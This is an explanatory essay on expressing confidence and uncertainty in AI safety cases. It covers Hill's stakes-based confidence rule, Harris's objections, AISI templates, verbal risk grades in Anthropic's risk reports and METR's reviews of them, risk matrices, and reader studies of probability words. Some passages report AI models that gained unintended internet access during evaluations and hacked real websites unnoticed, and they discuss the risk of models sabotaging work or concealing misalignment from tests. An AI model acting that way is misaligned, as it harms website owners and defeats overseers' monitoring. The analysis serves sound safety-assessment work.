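Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, proposes that decision-makers with several ranges choose between them according to the stakes. The higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence a belief needs before it may influence that decision. People can use the small set and its narrow ranges for a minor decision, but they should use a larger set for a grave one, which also contains distributions they consider less plausible but are not willing to ignore.

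If every payoff in a decision becomes 1,000 times larger, the best option under expected value stays the same, and so does the best option under maximin. Bradley and colleagues compare building a nuclear plant near a town with riding a bus without a ticket. Both might have a small, imprecise probability of a bad outcome, and their payoffs might even be in proportion, but it seems reasonable to be more cautious about the plant.

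Hill's rule selects a set of distributions, and the decision-maker then applies one of the usual rules to that set. The table uses the payoffs from the deployment decision.

| Rule applied to the set | 0–1% (medium confidence) | 0–6% (high confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Delay | Withhold |
| 80% weight on the best case | Deploy | Delay |
| Reject an option only if another is better throughout the range | Deploy or delay | Any of the three |

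Delaying is best under maximin because its worst expected value across the 0–1% probability range is 0.2, compared with 0 for both deploying and withholding. A developer might accept medium confidence for a trial with a few hundred users, and a regulator might demand high confidence for a worldwide release.

Hill calls the function that matches stakes to confidence levels a "cautiousness coefficient". It expresses a value judgement, so he assigns it to the policymaker and leaves the ranking of distributions to the experts. He imagines two people, Ann and Bob, who use maximin to evaluate a billion-dollar bet on drawing a black ball from an urn of unknown mixture. Ann uses a probability range of 0–100% and Bob uses 25–75%. We can't tell from these ranges alone whether Bob knows something about the urn or is more willing to gamble. Under Hill's model, two people with the same nested sets have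 the same beliefs, and any difference in which set they use reflects their caution.

This addresses the earlier problem of authors who quietly inflate an upper probability, because a safety team would report both ranges and the regulator would choose between them openly. But a decision can still be made cautious in two ways, by the choice of confidence level and by the choice of rule. Maximin over 0–1% and the 80% rule over 0–6% both lead to delay. A regulator who asks for high confidence and then applies maximin is being cautious twice, and should do so only on purpose.

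Bradley and colleagues considered weighting each distribution by the team's confidence in it and averaging the results. This requires the team to quantify how much more confident it is in one distribution than another, but the IPCC's confidence levels only rank them. Averaging also turns the set of distributions back into a single probability.

One drawback of Hill's rule is that the price a person will pay for a bet need not rise in proportion to the prize. In Hill's example, someone has seen two balls drawn, one of them black, from an urn of 100 black and white balls, at least 10 of which are black. That person might pay no more than $1 million for a bet on black with a $10 million prize, but much more than 10 cents if the prize is $1. Hill argues that this is not irrational, and that experiments show people do not keep to fixed proportions anyway.

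The rule gives developers a way to avoid scrutiny. A developer planning a release to a million users could present it as 100 separate releases to 10,000 users each. If each counted as a low-stakes decision, maximin over 0–1% would approve a delayed version of every one, although maximin over 0–6% would have blocked the release as a whole. The 100 releases would also go wrong together if the volunteers were unrepresentative. A regulator using Hill's rule would therefore have to judge the stakes of the whole programme.

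### Harris's objections

Harris (2025), in *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, argues that the IPCC could not coherently use Bradley and colleagues' model. Her main complaint is that Bradley and colleagues never say what kind of probability a likelihood term expresses. She finds two coherent answers but thinks neither suits the IPCC.

On one reading, a likelihood is an estimate of an objective chance, such as the chance that a coin lands heads. The nested sets then contain possible values of that chance, and confidence is the authors' degree of belief that a given set contains the true value. This reading makes sense, but it doesn't fit climate sensitivity well, because the published distributions mostly express incomplete knowledge of a physical quantity rather than randomness in the climate.

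On the other reading, a likelihood is the range of degrees of belief that the authors could hold given all the evidence. Harris considers this reading more plausible, but doubts that authors have the distributions they would need. A 2020 study was among the first to combine several lines of evidence on climate sensitivity into one distribution. It used a particular prior, assumed the lines of evidence were independent and made no allowance for unknown unknowns. Most other climate variables have received even less attention.

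Authors who had a full set of distributions would still have to rank them by plausibility. One might come from a different prior and another from a different assumption about independence. Harris knows of no principled way to rank them in the philosophical literature or in applied statistics.

Authors could instead use the distributions published in individual studies, which Harris suspects is what Bradley and colleagues have in mind. But each of these distributions uses only part of the evidence, so it does not represent anyone's overall belief. A reviewer suggested to Harris that they could be treated like the opinions of imperfect experts. She replies that authors should combine the evidence into one distribution, because ranking the partial ones would produce "arbitrary numerical ranges". Dethier supports part of this argument, noting that such studies often use priors designed to be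 as uninformative as possible, so the results need not match the beliefs of the IPCC's authors.

Harris also rejects the idea that confidence in the model measures Keynes's weight of evidence. If every distribution takes account of all the evidence, then every set is based on the same evidence and should have the same confidence level. If authors instead added evidence at each level and recalculated, the new set might not contain the old one.

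She is right about Keynes's term, since widening a range adds no evidence. But the same evidence can support one statement more strongly than another. If every success rate seemed equally plausible before the 200 failures, the volunteers' rate is now about 87% likely to be below 1% and more than 99.9% likely to be below 5%. The model depends only on this difference in support, not on the term used for it.

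Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, reply that Harris misunderstood them on two points. They defend trading precision for confidence and blame opposition to it on an "overzealous Bayesianism" that does not suit the IPCC. They also say that their model does not require any one procedure for reaching confidence levels, and that the sixth IPCC report used a version of the procedure Harris criticises. The IPCC's use of it is good evidence that authors can carry out the procedure, but does not show that they have a principled way to rank distributions.

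### Can teams agree on a level?

Two teams may also mean different things by "high confidence". Bradley and colleagues accept that their model needs a common scale. Harris thinks authors are very unlikely to develop one as long as they cannot rank their distributions.

Hill proposes a confidence scale based on an urn of 20 balls, each red or blue. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back, and exactly half of the draws are red. The reference claim is that the next ball has at least a 40% chance of being red. This claim deserves more confidence after 100 draws than after 10. A team rates its confidence in a finding by choosing the number of draws that would make it equally confident in the reference claim. Two teams that choose the same number have the same level of confidence, if everyone agrees that more draws justify more confidence. Hill has built a web tool for collecting these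 ratings.

Hill leaves open how to measure the weight behind different reference claims. One option he mentions is to start by treating all mixtures as equally likely and calculate the probability that the claim is true. That probability is about 68% after two draws, 81% after 10 and 99.6% after 100. But the confidence scale then becomes an ordinary scale of degrees of belief, and a team could report the percentage instead.

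Drawing from an urn is a natural comparison for the 200 tests because both are repeated trials. It is much harder to say how many draws would match a team's confidence that the volunteers resemble real criminals. Two people could give very different numbers and have no way to tell whether they disagree about the resemblance or about the scale.

### Which objections apply to AI safety

Harris's objection about the meaning of likelihood is weaker for the running example than for climate sensitivity, which has only one value. She concedes that the model might work in theory where likelihoods are objective. People can attempt a cyberattack many times, and a certain share of those attempts will succeed. That share may change as attackers adapt, so a developer would have to specify a period, such as the first three months after release.

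On this reading, a team can also replace the confidence levels with degrees of belief. Suppose it is 80% sure that the success rate among real attackers is at most 1%, and 95% sure that it is at most 6%. In the worst case, the rate is exactly 1% with probability 0.8, exactly 6% with probability 0.15, and 100% with probability 0.05. The probability that the next attempt succeeds is then at most

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.067,

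or 6.7%. The 80% statement alone would give a limit of 20.8%, and the 95% statement alone would give 10.7%. Reporting at two levels therefore tells a decision-maker more than either statement could. But this works only if the team can defend the 80% and the 95%, and teams often turn to verbal levels because they can't.

A one-off event such as losing control of an AI system has no success rate to estimate, so a likelihood could express only a degree of belief. All of Harris's objections to that reading would then apply.

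The shortage of distributions is worse for AI, where hardly any published study gives a distribution for the harm in question. But a developer doesn't have to assemble its sets from other people's studies. One team may control the whole safety case, so it can start from all its evidence and vary one assumption at a time, as in the running example. This avoids Harris's problem with distributions that each use part of the evidence. The team could also leave out any assumption that would produce an unwelcome range, so outside reviewers should be able to add assumptions of their own.

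The ranking problem applies here because nothing in the 200 tests shows that high confidence should allow for a 5% doubt about the volunteers. Allowing for 2% would give a range of 0–3%, or "extremely unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, while allowing for 20% would give about 0–21%, or "unlikely". The size of this allowance affects the decision less than the wording. Under maximin, any doubt above about 1% changes the choice from delaying to withholding, so reviewers who allow for 2%, 5% or 20% would all withhold the model.

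A developer can avoid much of the dispute by stating the assumption behind each range. For example, it could write "0–1% if the volunteers are representative, and 0–6% allowing for a 5% chance that they are not". This contains everything in the two-level statement except the labels "medium" and "high". Readers who think 5% is too low can substitute another figure, which they could not do if the statement said only "high confidence".

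Calibration matters less inside a single safety case, where the same people can apply the levels throughout. Differences in calibration become a serious problem when a regulator compares developers, especially if a law makes release depend on "high confidence" and each company decides what that means. A company that allows for only 1% doubt about its testers would pass more easily than one that allows for 5%, even if their models were identical. The regulator could prevent this by specifying the doubts that every developer must allow for at each level.

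## Qualitative grades in safety case templates and developers' risk reports

A regulator that made a model's release depend on "high confidence" would have to tell developers what that grade requires. A natural place to look for a definition is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which publishes template arguments and checklists for developers to copy. Three of its documents cover misuse, but none defines a grade of confidence.

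| Document | Test of acceptable risk | Treatment of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber inability template (2024) | A qualitative threshold, "no unacceptable cyber risk" | Claims are either supported or not |
| Safeguard evaluation principles and template (2025) | Requirements that the developer sets for itself | A written justification |
| Example misuse safety case (2025) | A level of estimated risk fixed in advance | No grade, but the estimate changes as new evidence arrives |

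In the cyber template, which AISI wrote with the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold because nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. Test scores don't convert into a probability of harm, and connecting them to a limit such as 1 in 10,000 would make the methods seem more rigorous than they are. Goemans and colleagues admit that their threshold leaves "significant room for interpretation", but consider it the most honest choice for now.

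That is a good reason not to give an unsupported number, but somebody still has to interpret "unacceptable". In the earlier example, a 0.5% chance of success per attempt meant about $10 million of damage a year. One official might accept that much damage from a very useful model and another might not, and the wording of the top claim is compatible with either decision. Goemans and colleagues leave the acceptable level, which also depends on the model's benefits, to be decided outside the safety case.

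The safety case template for inability arguments acknowledges that its claims are binary, so a claim with enough evidence counts as simply true. The AI Security Institute's summary of the template, *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, treats confidence as a matter of degree. Confidence should fall as test results approach the threshold, because small errors in the tests or the threshold then matter more. If the threshold is 50% of the tasks, a model that solves 5% and a model that solves 45% both pass, but only the first leaves much room for error.

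The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for evaluating measures meant to stop users from getting harmful help. Developers state what the safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, collect evidence, plan regular reassessment, and justify their conclusion that the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The developer judges what is sufficient, although AISI recommends showing the justification to outsiders.

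The example misuse safety case is more quantitative. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how a hypothetical developer hires people to attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to get past them. The developer combines these results with tests of dangerous capabilities and assumptions about attackers in an "uplift model" to estimate how far the safeguards reduce real misuse. After release, it keeps updating the estimate, for example with results from a bounty for defeating the safeguards. This gives a decision-maker a figure to compare with a limit, but the assumptions about attackers are as open to dispute as the doubt about the volunteers in the 200 attempts.

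### Grading one claim in the cyber template

In one branch of the cyber template, the claim is that the model cannot raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled type of attacker. The attacks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Testers can't attack real infrastructure, so Goemans and colleagues substitute capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a hidden string in a target system. The table below lists the steps from the test result up to the claim, with examples of evidence that should change the grade at each step.

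| Claim | Would lower the grade | Would raise the grade |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored below the threshold | A reviewer finds scoring errors | A second analysis gives the same score |
| Testers got the best out of the model | A new tool sharply improves its score | Further training on the tasks barely helps |
| The tasks represent real attacks | People who fail the tasks succeed in realistic settings | Forecasts based on the tasks hold up in new conditions |
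| The threshold separates the two skill levels | Real apprentices score below it | Trials with both groups show a clear gap |
| The model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level | A non-expert succeeds by a route the tasks omitted | Trials with determined non-experts all fail |

The claim about the result of the 200 attempts should get a high grade, since nobody disputes that every attempt failed, but the claim that the tests represent real attacks should get a low one. Goemans and colleagues mention that the adequacy of such an experiment depends on the participants' skill and determination. The last claim in the table depends on all the others, so its grade can't be higher than the lowest of theirs. More tests of the same kind would therefore not change its grade, while a smaller trial with well-paid, persistent volunteers might raise it.

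Grades would also draw attention to steps that have no support. Goemans and colleagues assume, without evidence, that they have considered every relevant aspect of the tasks and every important way of underestimating the model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* identifies a different gap in the template's claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. The template supports this claim with evidence of the developer's plans for detecting and responding to new attacks, but includes no argument for why that evidence is enough. Such plans may limit the damage from a new attack, but they are no reason to think the model can't help with one.

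### Four uses of "high"

A grade is only useful if readers know what it rates, and safety documents use the same few words for very different things.

Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. The research group MIT FutureTech separates severity from probability in a survey of experts on 24 AI risks. For each risk, the experts divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", according to how likely they think each level is over five years. The answers can therefore show that a risk has a small probability of catastrophic harm and a large probability of minor harm, which a single rating of "high" or "medium" would hide.

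A capability tier describes what a model can do, not how confident the developer is that it can do it. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. That July, the company treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" for biology as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The tier determined which safeguards OpenAI applied.

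Engineers also grade assurance by how much work goes into checking a system. The aircraft software standard DO-178C assigns level A to software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, and gives developers 71 objectives to meet. Level D, for minor failures, has 26. The level sets the amount of work according to the severity of a failure, but level A is not a probability that the software is correct. The industrial standard IEC 61508 does attach target failure probabilities to its four safety integrity levels. For a safety function that operates only occasionally, the target probability of failure on demand is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 at level 1, and between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 at level 4. Each level also comes with a set of required methods, but the assessor still has to judge how likely it is that a particular system meets the target.

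Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of AI companies. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but can rule out significant deception at the highest. Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. The levels rate the audit, not the model, so a level 2 audit could show very convincingly that a model is dangerous.

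Confidence in a claim is also a separate judgement. The developer in the running example might report that the attack would do severe damage, that the model's hacking ability is low, that an audit reached level 1, and that it has low confidence in the claim about real attackers. If it reported only "low risk", readers could not tell which of these judgements had led to the "low".

### Verbal verdicts and their reviewers

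Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several risk reports that state their verdicts in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that its models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The evaluation group METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the report's explanation that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of such actions. These phrases place the risk between negligible and significant, but a reader could put those boundaries at 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

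The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a "very low" risk of automating research and development in some field with catastrophic results. METR (2026) agreed with this rating but not with the argument for it. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR thought revealed little because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the rating on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests.

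"Very low" can't convey both that the conclusion is probably right and that the case does not establish it. METR's reviews come closer to doing so, because they assess the adequacy of the information separately from the rigour of the analysis. A month or two earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had found the evidence in another Anthropic document generally clear.

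In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the change as a higher estimate of risk, following recent cybersecurity incidents. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised the rating to allow for uncertainty, and wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

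The August report also rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic's best tests had become too easy to measure further gains in ability. Misalignment received the same grade, although Anthropic thought its arguments probably supported a lower one. Readers who saw only "low" could not tell these situations apart. If Anthropic had rated confidence separately, as climate scientists and intelligence analysts do, it could have written "very low risk, with less confidence than in February" for misalignment and "low risk, with reduced confidence" for research.

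The choice of word was also disputed. Anthropic gave one of its models access to internal messages and documents, had it review a draft, and published the review. The review described the decision to raise the misalignment verdict as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. This disagreement is useful information about the evidence that a single agreed word would have hidden.

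### How far outsiders can check a verdict

Two reviews of the August report differed in how much information the reviewers saw and how much control Anthropic had over what they published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed this review or removed any part of it, but made no redactions. For its review of the section on automated research, METR also saw extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from that review but had no general veto over its conclusions.

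METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also judged it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. These judgements are compatible because the threshold concerns how much AI speeds up research, not how much harm results. Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's "plausible" is no more precise than Anthropic's "low", and could describe a 20% or a 70% chance.

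Readers have little evidence with which to check METR's judgement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so the public knows where the gaps are. Beyond that, readers have to trust METR's grade of Anthropic's grade, so the strength of the audit deserves its own rating.

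### "Cannot rule out" and "no evidence of"

Developers often avoid a grade and write that they "cannot rule out" a danger. This is best understood as a claim about an upper probability. Suppose an assessor would rule out an event if its upper probability were below some level t. "We cannot rule it out" then means that

upper probability ≥ t,

and puts no limit on the lower probability, which may be zero. The phrase is hard to interpret because developers seldom state t. In the running example, a 5% doubt about the volunteers gave success by a real attacker a range of about 0–6%. A developer with t at 10% could rule out that success, and one with t at 1% could not, on exactly the same evidence.

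An assessor may also be able to judge what a model can't do even when its tests don't establish an upper limit. METR (2026) gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR reported that it was "not able to upper-bound" the model's capabilities with these tasks. It still judged the model likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the trend from earlier models. A reader who saw only the first statement might think METR had reached no judgment about the model's limits.

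"No evidence of harm" sounds like the opposite of "cannot rule out harm", but both can be true at once. A developer that had run no tests could truthfully write either. How much the absence of evidence is worth depends on the chance, d, that a search would have found the harm if it were there. If the probability of harm was h before a search that found nothing, and the search never raises false alarms, Bayes' theorem gives

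h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h).

If h is 10% and a search finds no harm, the probability of harm falls to about 1.1% if the search would detect harm 90% of the time, and to 5.3% if it would detect it half the time. It stays at 10% if the search could never detect harm. If nobody can defend a figure for h, the upper probability stays at 100% unless the search is certain to detect harm (d = 100%), so "no evidence of harm" doesn't set an upper limit by itself.

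Anthropic disclosed in its August report that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons were not running on the platforms where contractors rate the company's models. The Next Web puts the scale at roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so the usual review could not have found any misuse there, and the lack of alarms was no evidence of safety. Anthropic later had a model read every message the contractors had sent. Of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged, 757 came from Anthropic's own staff, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This search could have detected misuse, so its result is meaningful evidence, though how strong depends on how reliably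 the model flags dangerous conversations.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes the same objection to Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would catch a seriously misaligned model. He writes that in one set of evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. By contrast, METR's assessment of Opus 4.6 gave some weight to the lack of public reports that the model had automated a whole field of research, which seems fair because such an event would be hard to miss.

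### Combining grades

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists claims on its contents page with grades such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely", which the company has to combine. One of the main claims is that severe misalignment that appears across many situations but is unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim. Experience with earlier models and the alignment tests each indicate that such misalignment is "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately bad training and the details of the actual training process each indicate that it is "somewhat unlikely".

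Whether these add up to "very unlikely" depends on how they are related. Suppose the probability was 50% before any evidence, and that each "unlikely" line would on its own reduce it to 25% and each "somewhat unlikely" line to 40%. The odds would then fall to a third with each of the first pair and to two-thirds with each of the second. If the lines are independent, the combined odds are

1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/81,

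which is a probability of about 4.7%. If all four rely on the same observation, the probability stays near 25%. The lines do share a premise, because most of them assume that a misaligned model would have given itself away. Mowshowitz notes Anthropic's own warning that several claims would fail if its models turned out to be good at concealment.

Qualitative grades are also hard to add. A total risk can't be smaller than any of its parts, so Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's "low" rating for the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is enough to rule out an overall rating of "very low". Several "low" risks might also add up to a higher grade, but "low" has no defined boundaries, so nobody can say how many it would take.

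Many organisations combine probability and severity with a risk matrix, a grid that gives each pair of grades an overall grade. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose a probability counts as high if it is at least 1%, and damage counts as high if it is at least $100 million. A risk is "high" if both are high, "medium" if only one is, and "low" if neither is.

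| Risk | Probability | Damage | Expected damage | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9% | $90 million | $810,000 | Low |
| B | 1.1% | $10 million | $110,000 | Medium |
| C | 0.1% | $110 million | $110,000 | Medium |

Risk A is more than seven times as large as either of the others but gets the lowest grade. A developer that dealt with "medium" risks first would do worse than one that chose at random. Cox found that such errors are most serious when probability and severity are negatively correlated, as they often are if more severe attacks are harder to carry out. The grades are also very coarse. A 1% chance of losing $100 million and a 50% chance of losing $10 billion are both "high", although the second has 5,000 times the expected damage.

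Adding rows and columns makes these errors smaller but does not remove them. A matrix can still help a team sort a long list of hazards quickly. But a team can notice the errors only if it knows the underlying figures well, and in that case it could multiply the figures instead of using the matrix.

### Grades that outsiders can audit

The best defence of verbal grades is that a reviewer can check one if the author has published its criteria and listed the open defeaters. A developer could use a scale like this hypothetical one for its confidence in a claim:

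| Grade | Criteria |
|---|---|
| High | Two independent kinds of evidence agree, outsiders have checked both, and no open defeater could reverse the claim |
| Moderate | One sound kind of evidence supports the claim, and open defeaters could weaken it but not reverse it |
| Low | At least one open defeater could reverse the claim |

On this scale, the claim that real attackers would hardly ever succeed gets a "low" until the doubt about the volunteers is resolved, while the claim that another similar volunteer would fail gets a "moderate". The developer knows which evidence would raise each grade. A regulator can dispute either one by pointing to a criterion, whereas a reviewer given only a 2% estimate could only answer with a different number.

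METR's review of Anthropic's February report shows that this kind of audit is possible. The reviewers found the miscounted survey answer and the weak questions because Anthropic had given its reasons as well as its verdict. The limitations section of the August report also covers the possibility that the models conceal more, and recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. These are defeaters, and a reviewer can ask how much each would change the verdict if it were true.

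An audited grade can still be wrong if an important defeater is missing from the list. The February report did not consider the contractors' platforms, so reviewers who checked only the listed reasons would have passed its verdict on chemical and biological weapons. When Anthropic found the gap in its filters, it changed that verdict from "very low" to "low" and acknowledged an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

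Criteria can also change between editions. Anthropic's earlier threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and its current one covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The change may be justified, but readers can't compare verdicts from before and after it unless the developer also grades its models against the old wording. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings include the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Developers could apply the same rule to their own grades.

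### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security commits companies that sign it to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. They may express these estimates in numbers, words or both. The Code's examples include a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a matrix that uses percentage ranges for probability and ranges in euros for damage.

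A developer can therefore satisfy this requirement with a risk matrix, even one with the errors Cox described. The Code does not prescribe a common scale, so one company's "moderate" may not mean the same as another's.

The Code treats uncertainty more strictly. Companies must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, for deciding whether the model is acceptable. They must also include a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The Code's examples of what the margin should account for include tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability and the past accuracy of similar assessments. This is similar to AISI's advice that confidence should fall as results approach a threshold, but the Code requires developers to respond to greater uncertainty with a larger safety margin.

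Developers also have to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that explains why its risks are acceptable, describes the safety margin, and names foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In the example of the 200 attempts, the report could rate the risk as "low", but its safety margin would have to allow for the volunteers being unrepresentative. The report could list a working method for the attack appearing online as one of the conditions that would overturn the justification.

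## What readers understand from words, numbers and grades

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer can describe a risk in words, numbers or both. The choice matters because many people read a probability word quite differently from how its author defined it. Most of the evidence comes from members of the public, including students, who read about the climate, world affairs or official statistics. The main experiments didn't test statements about AI risk or include company executives or safety assessors, so they are an imperfect guide to how people read safety cases.

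### Probability words with and without their ranges

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 people from a US university community, 60% of them students. Each person read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability that the authors had in mind. One group saw only the probability words, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's own range beside each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range inside it.

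When readers saw a word without a range beside it, 53% of their best estimates fell outside the IPCC's official range, and the errors tended towards 50%. The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as 0–10%, but the median reader put it at 33%, the same as for "unlikely". A quarter of participants read "very likely" (90–100%) as less than 70%. Printing a range beside the word reduced the share of estimates outside the official range to 41%. The median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%, still above the official maximum of 10%.

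The wording of the sentences may have caused some of this confusion. Budescu and colleagues reworded four sentences to get enough examples of the negative terms, and some became double negatives, such as a claim that cyclones were unlikely not to become more intense. A reader who lost track of the negatives could easily give a high number. The findings are therefore least reliable for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", which are the terms people writing a safety case need most.

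Budescu and other colleagues later found the same pattern in larger surveys of the US public in 2012 and of readers in 24 countries in 2014. Budescu (2016) explains in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that the international survey collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, and that readers in every sample placed the probabilities closer to 50% than the authors intended. Printing the range beside the word also made readings in different languages more alike, which would help an international panel on AI.

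In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test with the US intelligence scale. They showed eight statements from US intelligence reports to 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia. The table compares the four experiments by the share of best estimates that fell inside the official range.

| Experiment | Readers | Without a range beside the word | With a range beside the word |
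|---|---|---|---|
| University study, 2009 | 223 people, 60% students | 47% | 59% |
| US survey, 2012 | General public | 21% (19% with a table available) | 30% |
| International survey, 2014 | Almost 11,000 responses | 27% (table available) | 40% |
| Wintle and colleagues, 2019 | 924 members of the public | 59% (64% with a table available) | 82% |

The US band for "very likely" is 15 points wide and the IPCC's is 10, so a rough guess is more likely to land inside the US band. The higher figures in the last row therefore don't show that people understand intelligence reports better than climate reports. Wintle and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which compared each reader's whole range with the official one. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the ranges shared 10 of the 19 points they covered together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap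 was 32% for words alone and 66% with the range in brackets.

A table of definitions helped very little because few people used it. In the 2014 survey, readers opened it only one time in eight. Wintle and colleagues told participants the table was available, but fewer than half clicked on it, and those who did consulted it for about two of the eight statements. A developer that defines "very unlikely" in an appendix can therefore expect most readers to use their own definition.

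Readers' own definitions of these words can differ greatly from the author's. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research, reports that one person may take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%, and that each tends to use their own meaning consistently. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pooled studies of medical terms and found that, on average, people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk. If a developer calls a 1-in-10,000 harm "rare", readers could overestimate the risk by a factor of 1,000.

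Small differences in format also affect what readers understand. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which readers came closer to the intended meaning of "unlikely" when the range appeared as "0–33%" than as "<33%". The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment that compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". When the word came first, people tended to choose outcomes at the far end of the possible range or beyond it, as if "unlikely" described things that never happen. When the number came first, their errors fell about evenly on either side of the correct answer. This suggests that a safety case should put the number first, as in "0–1% (exceptionally unlikely)", although the experiment tested a single percentage, not a range.

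### Scales built from ordinary usage

Another remedy is to redefine the terms to match what people already take them to mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, asked US readers what four of the IPCC's terms meant to them. One of their two methods for setting new ranges put the boundary between neighbouring terms at the point where readers were equally likely to use either. They then checked the new scales against the answers of British and Australian readers. About 40% of those readers' estimates fell inside the new ranges and about 26% fell inside the IPCC's, even though the readers had access to the IPCC's table.

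The new scales would be a poor choice for AI safety. "Very unlikely" covers 0–15%, which is even coarser than the IPCC's range. "Likely" begins at 40% or 45%, depending on the method, so an author could use it for an event with a less than even chance of happening. Part of the improvement comes from widening the ranges of the two extreme terms, which makes readers' estimates more likely to fall inside them.

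Special words for very small probabilities might not help either. Wintle and colleagues found that people took "almost no chance" to mean a higher probability than the US definition allows, which is another reason to print the number.

### How professionals read the terms

Few studies have tested the people who write or use official assessments. Ho and colleagues built a second set of scales from the answers of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and checked it with 27 British analysts. They concluded that what analysts mean by probability terms and the meanings in the official US and British scales "simply do not match". The samples are small, but the results suggest that professional experience does not remove this mismatch.

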